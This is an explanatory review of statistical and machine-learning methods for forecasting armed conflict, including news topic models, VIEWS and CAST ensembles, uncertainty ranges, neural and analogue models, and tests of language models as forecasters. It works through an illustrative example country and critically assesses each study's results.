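Mueller and Rauh (2021), in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, measured how quickly the risk of new violence falls once the killing stops. Using UCDP's records for about 190 countries from 1989 to 2020, they counted an onset whenever a month with at least one death followed a month with none. Just after a conflict stops, the risk of violence returning the next month is close to 40%. It drops to about 0.5% a month after two years and about 0.2% after ten. Almost 90% of the 2,112 onsets came within two years of the previous conflict.

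By this rule, Karania has two onsets, in September and November. A model based only on the date of the last death would put the risk at 0.5% or less for September, because the country had been at peace for five years, and at nearly 40% for November, because people had died in September.

A forecaster can therefore get an excellent overall score just by looking up when the last death occurred. But diplomats learn almost nothing from such a forecast, because they already know that a country just out of a war may slip back. So in the 2021 paper, Mueller and Rauh tested their forecasts on a strict version of the hard problem, counting only outbreaks after at least ten years without a death. They argue that these outbreaks are the most worth preventing, because even a small one can start a cycle of violence.

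There are few first outbreaks to learn from. Only a little over 200 of the 2,112 onsets came after more than two years of peace, or about seven a year worldwide, and fewer still came after ten years of peace.

### From articles to topic shares

Mueller and colleagues download articles that name a country or its capital in the headline or opening paragraph. Their sources are the *New York Times*, the *Economist*, the Associated Press, BBC Monitoring and LatinNews. They had more than six million documents by August 2023 and used about five million of them to estimate topics. BBC Monitoring supplied about 70% of those.

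An algorithm called latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) then finds topics in the articles. A topic is a list of probabilities, one for each word. An economics topic might give high probabilities to "inflation" and "investment" and a very low one to "troops". LDA treats each article as a mixture of topics, such as 60% economics, 30% politics and 10% military. It starts with a rough guess and repeatedly adjusts both the word probabilities and the mixtures until they fit the articles well. The researchers don't choose the subjects in advance, but name the topics afterwards by reading their most probable words.

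The team uses few topics, with 30 in the main 2021 tests and 15 in the version Mueller and colleagues describe. With more topics, some would fit only one war or region and be no help elsewhere.

For each country and month, the program averages the mixtures of all articles about that country. It then smooths the shares over time, giving each month 80% as much weight as the month after it, and more weight to months with more words. If every month has the same number of words, the smoothed share is 0.2 times this month's share plus 0.8 times last month's smoothed share.

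Suppose trade usually makes up 30% of the news about Karania and terrorism 5%. In the summer before the September outbreak, companies put off deals and reporters write more about bomb threats in the north.

| Month | Trade | Terrorism | Trade, smoothed | Terrorism, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to May | 30% | 5% | 30% | 5% |
| June | 24% | 8% | 28.8% | 5.6% |
| July | 18% | 12% | 26.6% | 6.9% |
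| August | 12% | 20% | 23.7% | 9.5% |

By August the terrorism share is four times its usual level, but the smoothed share has not quite doubled. Smoothing keeps one odd month of coverage from setting off an alarm, but it also delays the warning when a country deteriorates quickly.

### From topic shares to a probability

A random forest combines the smoothed shares with the country's history of violence, including the number of months since the last death. The forest consists of hundreds of decision trees, each a branching series of yes-or-no questions. The first question in one tree might be whether violence has killed anyone in Karania in the past two years. It has not, so the next question is whether the smoothed trade share is below 25%, which is true for the first time in August. If violence followed in 2% of past country-months with the same two answers, the tree's forecast is 2%.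 The forest averages the forecasts of all its trees. At a 2% risk, peace is by far the most likely outcome, but the risk is at least four times what Karania's history alone would suggest.

Mueller and Rauh published a simplified decision tree that first splits country-months by their share of news on international relations. Violence broke out in 4.1% of the country-months with little such news and in 1.9% of the rest. The full forest has 400 trees, each up to eight splits deep. These trees tend to split on past violence first and on the news later, so the news matters most for countries that have been at peace.

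In the months before an outbreak that followed ten years of peace, the terrorism topic took up almost twice as much of the news as in peaceful months. News about the economy, trade, transport and international relations took up less than usual. A dataset such as ICEWS, which records specific types of event, would miss this drop in ordinary news because the drop is not itself an event.

Mueller and Rauh re-estimated the topics and retrained the random forest for every month from February 2005 to August 2020, using only articles and deaths from before that month. Estimating the topics once on all the articles would have leaked word patterns from later wars into the earlier forecasts.

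### How much the news adds

The table gives the ROC area for forecasts of any death in the next month.

| Predictors | All outbreaks | Outbreaks after ten years of peace |
|---|---|---|
| News topics only | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Past violence only | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Across all outbreaks, adding news to a model that already includes the time since the last conflict deaths does not improve its forecasts. But for outbreaks after ten years of peace, past violence predicts no better than chance, and all of the model's skill comes from the news. News gives better forecasts than past violence from about 30 months after the last conflict. When Mueller and Rauh forecast a year ahead instead of a month, the ROC area for the hard cases fell only to 0.73.

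The model could score well by always ranking tense countries above calm ones, much as a model based on regime type does, so a ROC area of 0.79 does not necessarily mean that it can predict when an outbreak will come. Mueller and Rauh offer some evidence that it does more than rank countries, since many of the shifts in topic shares remained when they compared each country only with itself. But they did not report a ROC area for timing alone, so it is unclear how much of the 0.79 comes from identifying the month and how much from identifying the country.

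The model gives many false alarms when it forecasts outbreaks after long periods of peace. Mueller and colleagues (2024) tested forecasts of "armed conflict" within the next 12 months. For all outbreaks, the combined model could find half of them while keeping more than 80% of its warnings correct. For outbreaks after more than five years of peace, it found about 20% of them, and only about 20% of its warnings were correct. For every 100 such outbreaks, it would catch about 20, miss about 80 and give about 80 false alarms. The share of correct warnings is still well above the base rate of a few per cent, so an analyst could reasonably use them to choose which countries to study more closely, but they would be a poor basis for sending peacekeepers.

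The site publishes a text-only forecast and a combined one. The text-only model sometimes had higher precision on the hard cases at very low recall, because the combined model puts so much weight on past violence that it reacts little to the news. The text-only forecast also comes out in the first week of the month, while the combined forecast comes out after UCDP releases its monthly data around the 20th.

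The text-only model also seems to do better on escalation, but it misclassifies many more of the months in which nothing changes. Three months ahead, it correctly classified 82% of the rises to a higher level of deaths per head, against 71% for the combined model. Mueller and colleagues take this as a sign that news reports contain early signals of change. However, the text-only model has no data on past deaths, so it often places a country at the wrong level, and the test counts any difference from the country's recent level as a forecast of change. The model misclassified about 10,200 country-months in which the level stayed the same, almost half of them, against about 2,800 for the combined model.

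Nearly all of these scores come from retrospective tests, since only forecasts from July 2021 onwards were published before the events. With about seven outbreaks a year, it will take a long time to judge how well forecasts made in advance work for countries at peace. The retrospective scores were stable, with no consistent drop during the Covid-19 pandemic, even though news coverage changed everywhere at once.

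### Coverage and thresholds

Conflict Forecast covers 180 countries, according to the site's own account, *The Project*, which describes the same two kinds of outbreak as Mueller and colleagues. Every source sets the threshold for "any violence" at one death.

The threshold for "armed conflict" differs between sources. Mueller and colleagues use 0.5 deaths per million inhabitants in a month, *The Project* gives 5 per million, and an older University of Cambridge page gives 50 deaths regardless of population. In Karania, which has 20 million people, these thresholds equal 10, 100 and 50 deaths. The country had 52 deaths in November, including the villagers, so it crosses two of the three. The 2024 paper uses 0.5 throughout its definitions, so that is the figure to rely on. Because the team previously used 50 deaths, scores from its earlier and later work are not directly comparable.

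### Other ways to use the text

A topic model discards most of an article's content. For example, it gives "the army attacked the rebels" and "the rebels attacked the army" exactly the same topic shares. Croicu and von der Maase (2025), in *From Newswire to Nexus*, argue that topic models therefore miss valuable signals, and that topic shares are often useful only for whole countries.

Croicu and von der Maase trained language models on the news reports themselves. UCDP's coders had already linked many reports to particular events and armed groups. The researchers used these labelled examples to train a small model, ConfliBERT, to find more reports about the same groups, including reports of non-violent behaviour. They then trained two larger models to predict whether fighting between two particular groups would escalate, ease or stay level. They report better predictions than models that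 use only past violence. But they tested on the 25 pairs of warring groups that appeared most often in the news in late 2021. Every pair was already fighting and already in the news, so the test doesn't show whether the models could warn of a first outbreak.

*Text as Data for Crisis-Early Warning* (Walterskirchen 2026, *Conflict Management and Peace Science*) compares several text methods on the same conflict prediction task. The simplest count words from a list, either words about conflict or words with a positive or negative tone. Another places documents on a scale by their vocabulary. The paper also tests topic models and a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. It concludes that the choice of method should depend on which texts and other predictors a forecaster has. A team with years of UCDP data may therefore need a different method from a team that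 has only news.

### Language models as forecasters

Large language models, such as those behind chatbots, could skip these steps. A user could give the model a country and some recent news and ask for the probability of an outbreak. Such forecasts are hard to test because a model trained on text from 2023 may have read about the war it is supposed to predict. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) cites evidence that telling a model to ignore what it knows does not reliably work. A fair test has to use events that happened after the model's training data end.

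*Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (Nemkova, Lingareddy and colleagues, 2025) tested monthly forecasts by GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 for Ethiopia, Sudan, Somalia, Israel and Iran between 2020 and 2024. Both models were trained on text written during part of that period, so they may have already been exposed to reports of some of the events they were forecasting. The models made forecasts first using only their training, then with three months of news summaries and death counts. With the extra data, GPT-4's average error in forecasting deaths fell from 176 to 97 for Iran and from 218 to 94 for Israel, but rose slightly for Sudan and Somalia.

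The figures for Israel look like a copying error, because GPT-4's scores with the extra data are identical, on every measure, to LLaMA-2's scores without it. For Ethiopia, GPT-4's scores are exactly the same with and without the data. Only the improvement for Iran is free of such problems, and one country's result is very little evidence that recent news helps.

In *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, Nemkova (2026) tested whether Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o could predict if deaths over the next 30 days would be more than 30% above their recent level. This happened in 132 of the 660 cases, which covered 22 countries. Nemkova scored the answers with F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR / (P + R). Warning every time gives a precision of 20% and a recall of 100%, so its F1 is 0.33.

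| Forecast | F1 |
|---|---|
| Warn every time | 0.33 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, country name and dates only | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o, country name and dates only | 0.33 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, with event counts | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o, with event counts | 0.17 |
| Logistic regression on 11 measures of recent violence | 0.40 |

Given only the country and dates, the models mostly based their predictions on the country's reputation. Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from the seven countries with the least English-language coverage per violent event, among them Myanmar and South Sudan. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in all 120 cases from Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland, so it missed the war that began in Israel in October 2023.

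The test is not quite fair to the language models, because their event counts stopped before the 30-day period that the regression used. Nemkova also did not separate cases from before and after the models' training cutoff, but that should have helped the language models, so it cannot explain why they did badly.

In *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?*, Nemkova and Indukuri (2026) tested the same two models on 310 cases from late 2023 to early 2026, nearly all from after the models' training data ended. The models received ACLED statistics, economic data and the forecasts of two conventional machine-learning models, and had to predict whether deaths would rise over the next two weeks. Llama's F1 score was 0.28 when it answered once and 0.38 when it had to name its main source of uncertainty, such as conflicting reports, and then follow an instruction designed for that problem.

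Nemkova and Indukuri did not compare these scores with a forecaster who always warns. Deaths rose in 65 of the 310 cases, so always warning would give an F1 of 0.35. The single answer scored lower than that, and the best method scored higher by less than its margin of error. All five countries in the test (Sudan, Ethiopia, Somalia, Myanmar and Ukraine) were already at war.

Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o are well behind the best models of late 2026, so these results may understate what current models can do. Li and colleagues tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash, on the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. The war started after the models' training data ended. The researchers gave the models the news up to each of 11 moments in the crisis and asked 42 questions whose answers could later be checked.

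On 27 February, the day before the strikes, the models' answers mostly treated the American military build-up as a sign of war. They differed on the peace talks in Geneva, with GPT-5.4 and Gemini rating it more likely than Claude did that Washington would put sanctions and diplomacy first. Across the whole crisis, the models were more reliable on economic and logistical questions than on political ones involving many parties.

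This is better evidence of sound reasoning than of early warning. The researchers chose the 11 moments afterwards, from the news and from interviews about what people remembered most vividly. One question dated 27 February refers to the announcement of the American operation. Because they studied a single crisis that did lead to war, they could not count false alarms. Later news may also have influenced the answers, since one they place at 28 February discusses Mojtaba Khamenei's appointment as supreme leader, which their own timeline dates to 3 March. The war was also not a first outbreak, as Iran had fought a 12-day war in June 2025.

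None of these tests shows whether a current language model can identify which peaceful countries are about to turn violent. To find out, researchers would have to ask a model about every peaceful country each month, publish the answers and wait. Because outbreaks after a long peace are so rare, they would need several years to get a clear result.

Researchers also use language models to produce data for other forecasting systems. Universität der Bundeswehr München's *symposium report 2025* (2025) describes work that extracts conflict events from historical news in several languages.

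### Prices, weapons and satellite images

Commodity prices change daily, and economists have long studied how they affect civil wars. If the price of a country's main export collapses, the government loses revenue and workers lose income. Mueller and Rauh tested the monthly prices of 60 commodities, weighted by how much of each a country exports. The prices had some predictive power on their own, but far less than past violence. Adding them to the model with news and past violence did not consistently improve it, and neither did adding neighbouring conflicts, child mortality and regime type, which resemble the Task Force's variables. Including this second group would also have made the forecasts slower and less complete, because the data arrive late and are missing for many countries.

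Arms deliveries might give earlier warning, because armies and rebels need weapons before they can fight. But governments also buy weapons to deter attacks, so a large purchase is an ambiguous signal. Smuggled weapons also leave few records.

Satellites can observe places that journalists cannot reach, but researchers have mostly used them in wars already under way. *An Open-Source Tool for Mapping War Destruction at Scale in Ukraine* (2024) uses satellite radar to estimate which buildings the war has damaged. This is monitoring, since the damage appears only after an attack. *The geometry of conflict* (2026), a paper on predicting deaths, cites a study in the *International Journal of Forecasting* that used satellite data to forecast fighting in the Syrian civil war. A test within that war can show whether satellite data help predict where fighting will spread, but not whether they would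 have helped predict the war's outbreak.

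## How does a model turn the data into a forecast?

A forecasting model takes in records of violence, income, rainfall and news as columns in a table, with one row for each place and month. The 2022 version of the VIEWS model (then spelled ViEWS) is a good example because its team explained each step from table to forecast in *Forecasting fatalities*. VIEWS has run a later version, fatalities003, since November 2025, so its current models and weights may differ from those described here.

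### From events to columns

The VIEWS table for Africa and the Middle East has a row for each of about 13,000 grid cells in each of 356 months, or more than 4.6 million rows. One row might describe December in the Karanian cell where the rebels ambushed the army convoy. At the end of that month, a forecaster wants to know how many people will die there in state-based fighting in March. Suppose December's seven deaths also happened in this cell, and the rebels killed the 12 villagers there. All numbers in this example are illustrative.

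A program first turns the death counts into columns that a model can use. A *lag* is the count from an earlier month, and a *spatial lag* is the count in the surrounding cells. A *decay function* measures how recently something happened:

decay = e^(−t/α)

Here *t* is the number of months since the cell last had a month with, say, five or more deaths, and α sets how quickly the value fades. If α is 12, the value is 1 in the month of the violence, 0.92 a month later, 0.37 after a year and 0.05 after three years.

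| Column | Value at the end of December |
|---|---|
| State-based deaths in December | 7 |
| State-based deaths in November | 26 |
| State-based deaths in neighbouring cells in November | 14 |
| Decay since a month with 5 state-based deaths | 1.00 |
| Decay since a month with 25 state-based deaths | 0.92 |
| Decay since a month with 100 state-based deaths | 0 |
| Decay since a month with 5 one-sided deaths | 0.92 |

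For cells, the VIEWS team trained 12 smaller models instead of one large model on every column. Most of them cover a single theme, such as conflict history, protests, drought, or terrain and distance to the capital. One uses the number of rebel groups in and around each cell, including groups too small for UCDP's annual data. Another uses the distance to the nearest past battle in space and time combined, so a battle 50 km away last month can count as closer than one in the same cell ten years ago.

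For countries, the team tried 48 models, each pairing a set of columns with a learning method. The conflict-history set has 28 columns. Other sets have about 60 columns, mainly from V-Dem, or about 40 from the World Bank, or the news topics that Mueller and Rauh extract. Every country model also includes a few basic columns, such as last month's deaths and the population.

### One model for each horizon

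To forecast three months ahead, a model learns from rows that pair one month's columns with the deaths three months later. For example, the row for December 2009 pairs that month's columns with the deaths in March 2010. A forecast 12 months ahead needs different pairs, so VIEWS trains each model again for each of its 36 horizons.

The further ahead a model forecasts, the fewer recent rows it can learn from. For their entry to the 2023/24 VIEWS challenge, described in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2026) forecast December 2018 with data that ended 14 months earlier, in October 2017. The last row they could train on was August 2016, because its outcome fell in October 2017 and the outcomes of later rows fell after the data ended.

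The VIEWS team also split the years into three periods. It trained the country models on data from 1990 to 2012 and used their forecasts for 2013 to 2016, the *calibration period*, to correct them and decide how much weight each model should get in the combination. It then retrained the models on 1990 to 2016 and tested the combination on 2017 to 2020.

### Forests and boosting

Most VIEWS models consist of decision trees, as does the random forest behind conflictforecast.org. In a random forest, each tree learns from a different random sample of the rows and chooses each split from a random subset of the columns. The trees therefore make different mistakes, many of which cancel out when the forest averages their predictions.

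*Gradient boosting* builds the trees one after another. Suppose the first forecast is two deaths for a row in which seven people died, which leaves an error of five. The next tree is trained to predict the errors, and the program adds a small fraction of its prediction to the forecast. In one VIEWS model this fraction is 5%, so a tree that predicted the error exactly would raise the forecast from 2 to 2.25. After 100 such trees, almost none of the error would remain. The small steps make the model less likely to fit chance patterns in the training data.

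The ViEWS team had little success with simple neural networks and almost all the linear models it tried. Mittermaier and colleagues found that logistic regression did two to three times worse than tree methods at predicting whether anyone would die in a cell. Trees probably did better in this test than in the civil-war studies that Kapoor and Narayanan corrected because they learned from more than four million cell-months of data with detailed records of violence.

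### Will anyone die, and how many?

A *hurdle model* splits the forecast into two parts. One model, trained on all rows, estimates the probability that anyone will die. A second, trained only on rows with deaths, estimates how many will die if anyone does. For the ambush cell in March, the first might give 40% and the second ten deaths, so the forecast is 0.4 × 10 = 4 deaths. The split makes sense if what causes a war to break out differs from what makes it deadly.

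For random forests using conflict-history columns, adding a hurdle cut the squared error of the log death count from 0.55 to 0.42 at 12 months but raised it from 0.62 to 0.70 at 36 months.

A *Markov model* treats each country as being in one of four states: peace, escalation, conflict or de-escalation. The state in effect depends on whether anyone died this month and last month, so only two states are possible the next month. A country in peace or de-escalation will next be in peace or escalation, and a country in escalation or conflict will next be in conflict or de-escalation. Karania was at peace in August, escalated in September, de-escalated in October, escalated again in November and was in conflict by December.

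The model estimates the probability of each permitted move between states and the number of deaths to expect in each state. Suppose a country like Karania has an 80% chance of staying in conflict each month, and a 30% chance of escalating again after it de-escalates. The chance of deaths is then 80% in January and 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 70%, in February. The ViEWS team tried two Markov models, one of which used random forests for these estimates. That model had large errors in months when nobody died but was very precise in months when somebody did, so it was useful to combine with models that had the opposite weakness.

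### Combining the models

The accuracy of single models varied erratically with the input data and the forecast horizon. The random forest with V-Dem columns had a squared error of 1.86 at 12 months but 0.83 at 36 months. Its 12-month error was about four times that of the random forest with news topics. A plain average of all 48 models had a lower error than any one of them at every horizon.

The team chose 16 country models that did well and differed from one another for the version it meant to run every month. It then searched for better weights with a *genetic algorithm*, which starts with 100 random sets of weights and measures each set's error in the calibration period. The algorithm picks pairs of sets, favouring those with low errors, and combines some weights from each to make a new set. One time in five, it also replaces some weights with random ones. After 500 generations, the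 team takes the weights from the best sets. No model could count for more than 30%, so that the result would not depend on one model that happened to do well in the calibration period.

An illustrative forecast for Karania in March might combine five models like this:

| Country model | Deaths forecast | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict history, boosted trees | 18 | 0.25 | 4.5 |
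| Conflict history, random forest | 14 | 0.25 | 3.5 |
| News topics | 12 | 0.20 | 2.4 |
| Markov model | 10 | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| Mixture of all themes | 11 | 0.10 | 1.1 |
| Total | | 0.95 | 13.0 |

The weights need not add up to one, because the algorithm can also use them to raise or lower all forecasts together. Before this step, the team corrects each model's forecasts with a smooth curve fitted to the calibration period. Most models forecast too few deaths in the worst months, and the curve raises high forecasts without changing the order of the countries. The correction typically reduced the squared error by about 10%.

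Weighting helped more 36 months ahead, when forecasting was harder, than one month ahead. At one month, the weighted combination had an error of 0.227, against 0.233 for the plain average and 0.235 for the best single model, a trivial gain. At 36 months, the errors were 0.460, 0.541 and 0.593, respectively. The team seems to have picked the 16 models after seeing scores that included the test years, so the gain on new data may be smaller.

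The team also removed one model at a time from the plain average to see what each contributed. Seven conflict-history models and three news-topic models improved the average at every horizon. Models built around V-Dem or World Bank data mostly made it worse, which fits the evidence that structural factors add little to a detailed record of violence, but these data helped in models that mixed several themes.

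The team forecast each cell by averaging its 12 models. The models often disagreed about which cells would have deaths, so the averages came out far too small. The team then scaled each country's cells so that they added up to the country forecast. If the average for the ambush cell is 2.6 deaths and Karania's 100 cells add up to 6.5, the program doubles every cell to reach the country forecast of 13. The forecast for the ambush cell becomes 5.2.

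VIEWS publishes code that lists the raw variables, transformations and learning method for every sub-model. The weights that a genetic algorithm chose for the sub-models are stored in files that the team rarely updates, so each monthly release mostly involves running existing models on new data.

### CAST: one model, retuned every week

ACLED's CAST has a simpler design that uses one method, a fast form of gradient boosting called LightGBM, instead of a combination of models. ACLED chose it partly because its staff can easily retune it every week. ACLED trains the model on four-week periods going back to January 2018.

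Most of the predictors come from ACLED's records. They include recent battles and protests, violence in neighbouring provinces, peace agreements in the past six months, and an index of whether few or many armed groups carry out the violence. Population, infant mortality and V-Dem's measures of institutions cover conditions that change more slowly, and calendar variables account for seasonal patterns.

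CAST handles zeros through its training objective, the rule used to score the model's errors while it learns. The rule is based on the *Tweedie distribution*, which describes totals that are often exactly zero and sometimes large. Suppose a province averages 0.5 flare-ups every four weeks, and the number of violent events varies between flare-ups. The chance of no flare-up in a four-week period is e^(−0.5), or 61%, so a single distribution covers both quiet and violent periods.

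The variance of a Tweedie distribution is φ*μ*^*p*, where *μ* is the mean, φ sets the overall spread and *p* lies between 1 and 2. In training, the penalty for an error is therefore roughly the squared error divided by *μ*^*p*. If *p* is 1.5, the penalty for an error of ten events is about 12.5 when the forecast is four events, but only 0.1 when the forecast is 100. Under plain squared error, both penalties would be 100, and the largest wars would dominate the training.

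A hurdle model can distinguish a small chance of a massacre from a near-certainty of one or two deaths, even if both have the same mean. A Tweedie model with fixed φ and *p* cannot, because the mean alone determines the chance of zero deaths. CAST publishes an expected count with a high and a low scenario, which it has to derive from something other than the expected count.

### From one number to a range

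ACLED builds the high and low scenarios from the model's past errors, using a method adapted from *conformal prediction*. It reruns the model on earlier periods as if each were the present and records how far each forecast was from the actual count. It does this separately for every province, country and horizon, then finds the range that contains, say, 95% of the errors. If the forecast for Karania's northern province is 12 events, and 95% of past forecasts were between 8 events too high and 30 too low, the range is 4 to 42.

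The method assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, but it assumes that future errors will resemble past ones. A province with no violence since 2018 has past errors close to zero, so its range will be narrow even just before a first outbreak. There have also been fewer than 120 separate four-week periods since January 2018, and the model needs some of them for training, so a 95% range depends on only a few of the largest errors.

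A conformal range can contain the actual number of deaths 90% of the time overall but miss it in most violent months. About 870 of 1,000 typical country-months have no deaths, so a method could cover all of those and only 30 of the 130 violent months and still reach 90%.

The *bin-conditional* version of conformal prediction addresses this by sorting past cases into bins according to how many people actually died, and measuring the errors within each bin. The forecaster then tests every possible death count against the margin for its own bin. Suppose the forecast is 10 deaths, and the margins are 2 for months with no deaths, 12 for months with 1 to 30 deaths and 60 for months with more than 30. Zero is 10 away from the forecast, more than its margin of 2, so the forecaster excludes it. The counts from 1 to 22 stay in because they are within 12 of the forecast, and those from 31 to 70 stay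 in because they are within 60. This leaves a gap from 23 to 30, which the forecaster can fill in for simplicity. If the future resembles the past, the range now covers 90% of the violent months as well as 90% of the peaceful ones, but it is much wider.

Other methods produce a distribution directly. A *quantile regression forest* keeps the outcome of every past case that reaches the end of a branch, whereas an ordinary random forest keeps only the average. If five similar past cases had 1, 2, 2, 5 and 40 deaths, the ordinary forest would forecast 10, while the quantile forest would also show that four of the five had five deaths or fewer and one had 40. Mittermaier and colleagues tested such forests along with a boosting method that adjusts the parameters of a skewed bell curve, and the boosting method performed best in most of their tuning tests.

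They used sampling to combine it with a hurdle. If the chance of any deaths in the ambush cell is 40%, the program draws 400 death counts from the distribution for violent months and adds 600 zeros. The mean is still four deaths, but the sample also shows that the most likely outcome is no deaths and that there is a small chance of very many. Multiplying each draw by 40% would have given fractions of deaths and no zeros.

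In tests on 2018 to 2023, their main model had an average CRPS of 0.436 for cells, against 0.448 for the best simple rule, the past 12 months with neighbours. That is only about 3% better, and the gain was under half a percent in 2021 and 2022, when huge death tolls dominated the scores. On the ignorance score, which huge tolls affect much less, the model averaged 0.077 and the best simple rule 0.108. Mittermaier and colleagues also simulated forecasts of varying quality and concluded that small differences in these scores can reflect sizeable improvements. In one cell in Cameroon, near the Nigerian border, more than 99% of the draws were zeros, but a significant number of people died.

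### Learning patterns from the map itself

In the VIEWS and CAST models, people decide which lags and decay functions to compute, which involves guesswork. In *The Currents of Conflict*, von der Maase (2025) points out that the 2019 version of VIEWS let the influence of past violence halve every 12 months and gave little reason for that figure. He instead used the data to estimate how this influence fades, with a *Gaussian process*, a method that fits smooth curves and measures how uncertain they are.

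For each cell, his model treats the logged death count as the sum of two curves. The long-term curve changes so slowly that values three years apart still have a correlation of 0.96. The short-term curve is rougher, with a correlation of 0.93 between neighbouring months, 0.64 at three months and 0.04 after a year. A flare-up last month therefore helps predict the next few months but is almost no help a year ahead, while a decade of war helps predict fighting much further ahead. A further step spreads the influence of each conflict to nearby cells, so that a cell surrounded by fighting gets a higher value than one at the edge of the fighting.

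Von der Maase then fed four numbers from these curves into a set of random forests and tested the model on African cells from 2015 to 2017, the same test the VIEWS team had used in 2019. Its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.270, compared with 0.225 for VIEWS's own conflict-history model and 0.277 for its full combination, which had hundreds more columns. In the first three months, his model outperformed even the full combination. In the fourth, April 2015, it did much worse, because Nigeria's army had driven Boko Haram back and fighting had spread in Mali and along the border between Sudan and South Sudan.

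*Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (von der Maase, 2025) describes his second model, HydraNet, which treats the data like a film. Each month is an image, each grid cell is a pixel, and UCDP's three types of violence take the place of red, green and blue. Part of the neural network slides small filters over the map to find spatial patterns, such as a front line. Another part carries information from month to month. The network predicts the next image, uses that prediction as input for the following month, and continues this way for 36 months. To get a range of outcomes, the program runs the network 128 times, with different random parts switched off.

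Almost every pixel is zero, so Von der Maase trained the network on small patches of the map, at first mainly those with violence. He also used scoring rules that put extra weight on rare events. The table compares HydraNet with the 2020 version of VIEWS on African cells.

| Type of violence | Precision-recall area: HydraNet / VIEWS | ROC area: HydraNet / VIEWS | Brier score: HydraNet / VIEWS |
|---|---|---|---|
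| State-based | 0.304 / 0.272 | 0.907 / 0.921 | 0.009 / 0.005 |
| Non-state | 0.134 / 0.047 | 0.929 / 0.894 | 0.004 / 0.002 |
| One-sided | 0.162 / 0.138 | 0.884 / 0.900 | 0.007 / 0.003 |

Von der Maase's claim of the best performance so far on every task holds only for the precision-recall area, the score he tuned the network for. The network's Brier scores, where lower is better, are about twice those of VIEWS, and for state-based violence its score is worse than that of a forecast of no change (0.007). The emphasis on violent patches probably made its probabilities too high, so it is better for ranking cells than for estimating risk. The test dates are also unclear, because the paper's table gives 2016 to 2018 but its introduction implies 2017 to 2019. If the VIEWS scores come from different years, the two systems were not tested on the same wars.

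*Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (December 2025) presents a neural network that uses more than 100 predictors and is trained separately for each country or cell. Adjustable gates reduce the influence of unhelpful predictors. An *attention* layer, also used in modern language models, then weighs the past months against one another. The output is a distribution with a long tail and extra probability on zero, similar to a hurdle model.

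The test covered August 2024 to July 2025. For countries, DynAttn's typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) was 24% to 76% lower than that of VIEWS in all 12 months. For cells, it was about half that of VIEWS one month ahead, 5.0 against 10.4 deaths, but the two were level in months six to eight. In the seventh month both had an error of 50, which could result from a forecast that was off by about 5,700 deaths in one cell and exact in every other. The most likely candidate is a cell on the border between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Rwanda, where 8,814 people died during the test year.

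These gains are large enough that the comparison needs checking. It includes no simple baseline, such as repeating the last value, which would have done well in a year when the war in Ukraine accounted for a large share of deaths. Two of the rival models, PatchTST and DynENet, had errors so large that some were recorded as infinite, which suggests a faulty set-up more than a weak method. DynAttn's target also combines all three UCDP types of violence. If the rival VIEWS forecasts were its main ones, which cover only state-based deaths, the comparison penalized them for leaving out other deaths, such as most of the 10,029 in Mexico.

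Training a separate copy of the network for each cell also leaves each copy with little data, roughly 400 months to fit about 883,000 adjustable numbers. In a cell that has always been peaceful, every month is a zero, so the copy has no example of an outbreak to learn from.

*The geometry of conflict* (April 2026), by contrast, looks for similar episodes anywhere in Africa and the Middle East since 1989. Its model, ShapeFinder, turns the past 12 months of deaths in a conflict zone into a cloud of points in a cube whose axes are longitude, latitude and time. It then compares this cloud with past ones by calculating how much of one cloud would have to move, and how far, to turn it into the other. Because the model rescales every cube to the same size and also tries rotating it, it can match a slow war across a wide area with a quick one in a few districts.

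ShapeFinder collects what happened after each similar past episode and groups the outcomes. If violence stayed low in two of three past cases and escalated sharply in the third, it forecasts the average of the two low cases. For the border between Kenya and Somalia in the first half of 2023, VIEWS forecast more than seven deaths in 19 cells and ShapeFinder in eight, and the actual number of such cells was seven. The paper reports that ShapeFinder was more accurate than VIEWS's live forecasts across four six-month tests in 2022 and 2023.

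ShapeFinder had an advantage in that comparison because it used UCDP's final records, while VIEWS had made its forecasts at the time with provisional ones. ShapeFinder also chooses the most common outcome as its forecast, which hides the rarer escalations that an early-warning system most needs to show, although it does calculate their probability. It ignores isolated cells with violence, which make up 6% of active cells and might be where a new conflict is beginning.

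### History alone, and what a user can check

Von der Maase's two models and ShapeFinder use only past deaths, yet they come close to VIEWS or beat it on at least some scores. DynAttn uses many other predictors, but in its analysis the slowly changing ones added little to short-term forecasts. VIEWS also uses many variables but depends heavily on past conflict. The VIEWS team found that the latest month's death count alone accounted for about 91% of the variation in its country forecasts six months ahead, and 87% at 36 months. A simple model with only democracy and infant mortality accounted for 17%.

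A system that relies on conflict history needs only one data source, so it is cheaper and easier to keep up to date. But Mueller and Rauh's tests showed that this history is little help in forecasting for countries that have long been at peace. It also usually gives officials no explanation for a rise in a country's risk except that people have been dying there. HydraNet does not show even which past violence affected its forecast. *The geometry of conflict* notes that CAST and conflictforecast.org show users which variables or news topics are behind each forecast.

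Lists of influential variables can mislead, however. In *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)*, the forecast for Ukraine responded most strongly to life expectancy, and those for Mexico and Rwanda to the efficiency of industrial water use. These variables change slowly and probably stand in for some trend that the model picked up by chance. ShapeFinder's explanations are easier to check because an analyst can look up the past episodes behind a forecast and judge whether they resemble the present one.

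## How fine can the map and the calendar be?

An aid agency that wants to move food before fighting starts needs a forecast for a specific place and time, such as one grid cell in one month. A forecast for a whole country over a whole year is too coarse. But finer forecasts are much harder to get right, partly because a far smaller share of cell-months than country-months have any deaths. Records of where attacks happened are also less reliable at the scale of a cell, and data on many predictors are available only for whole countries.

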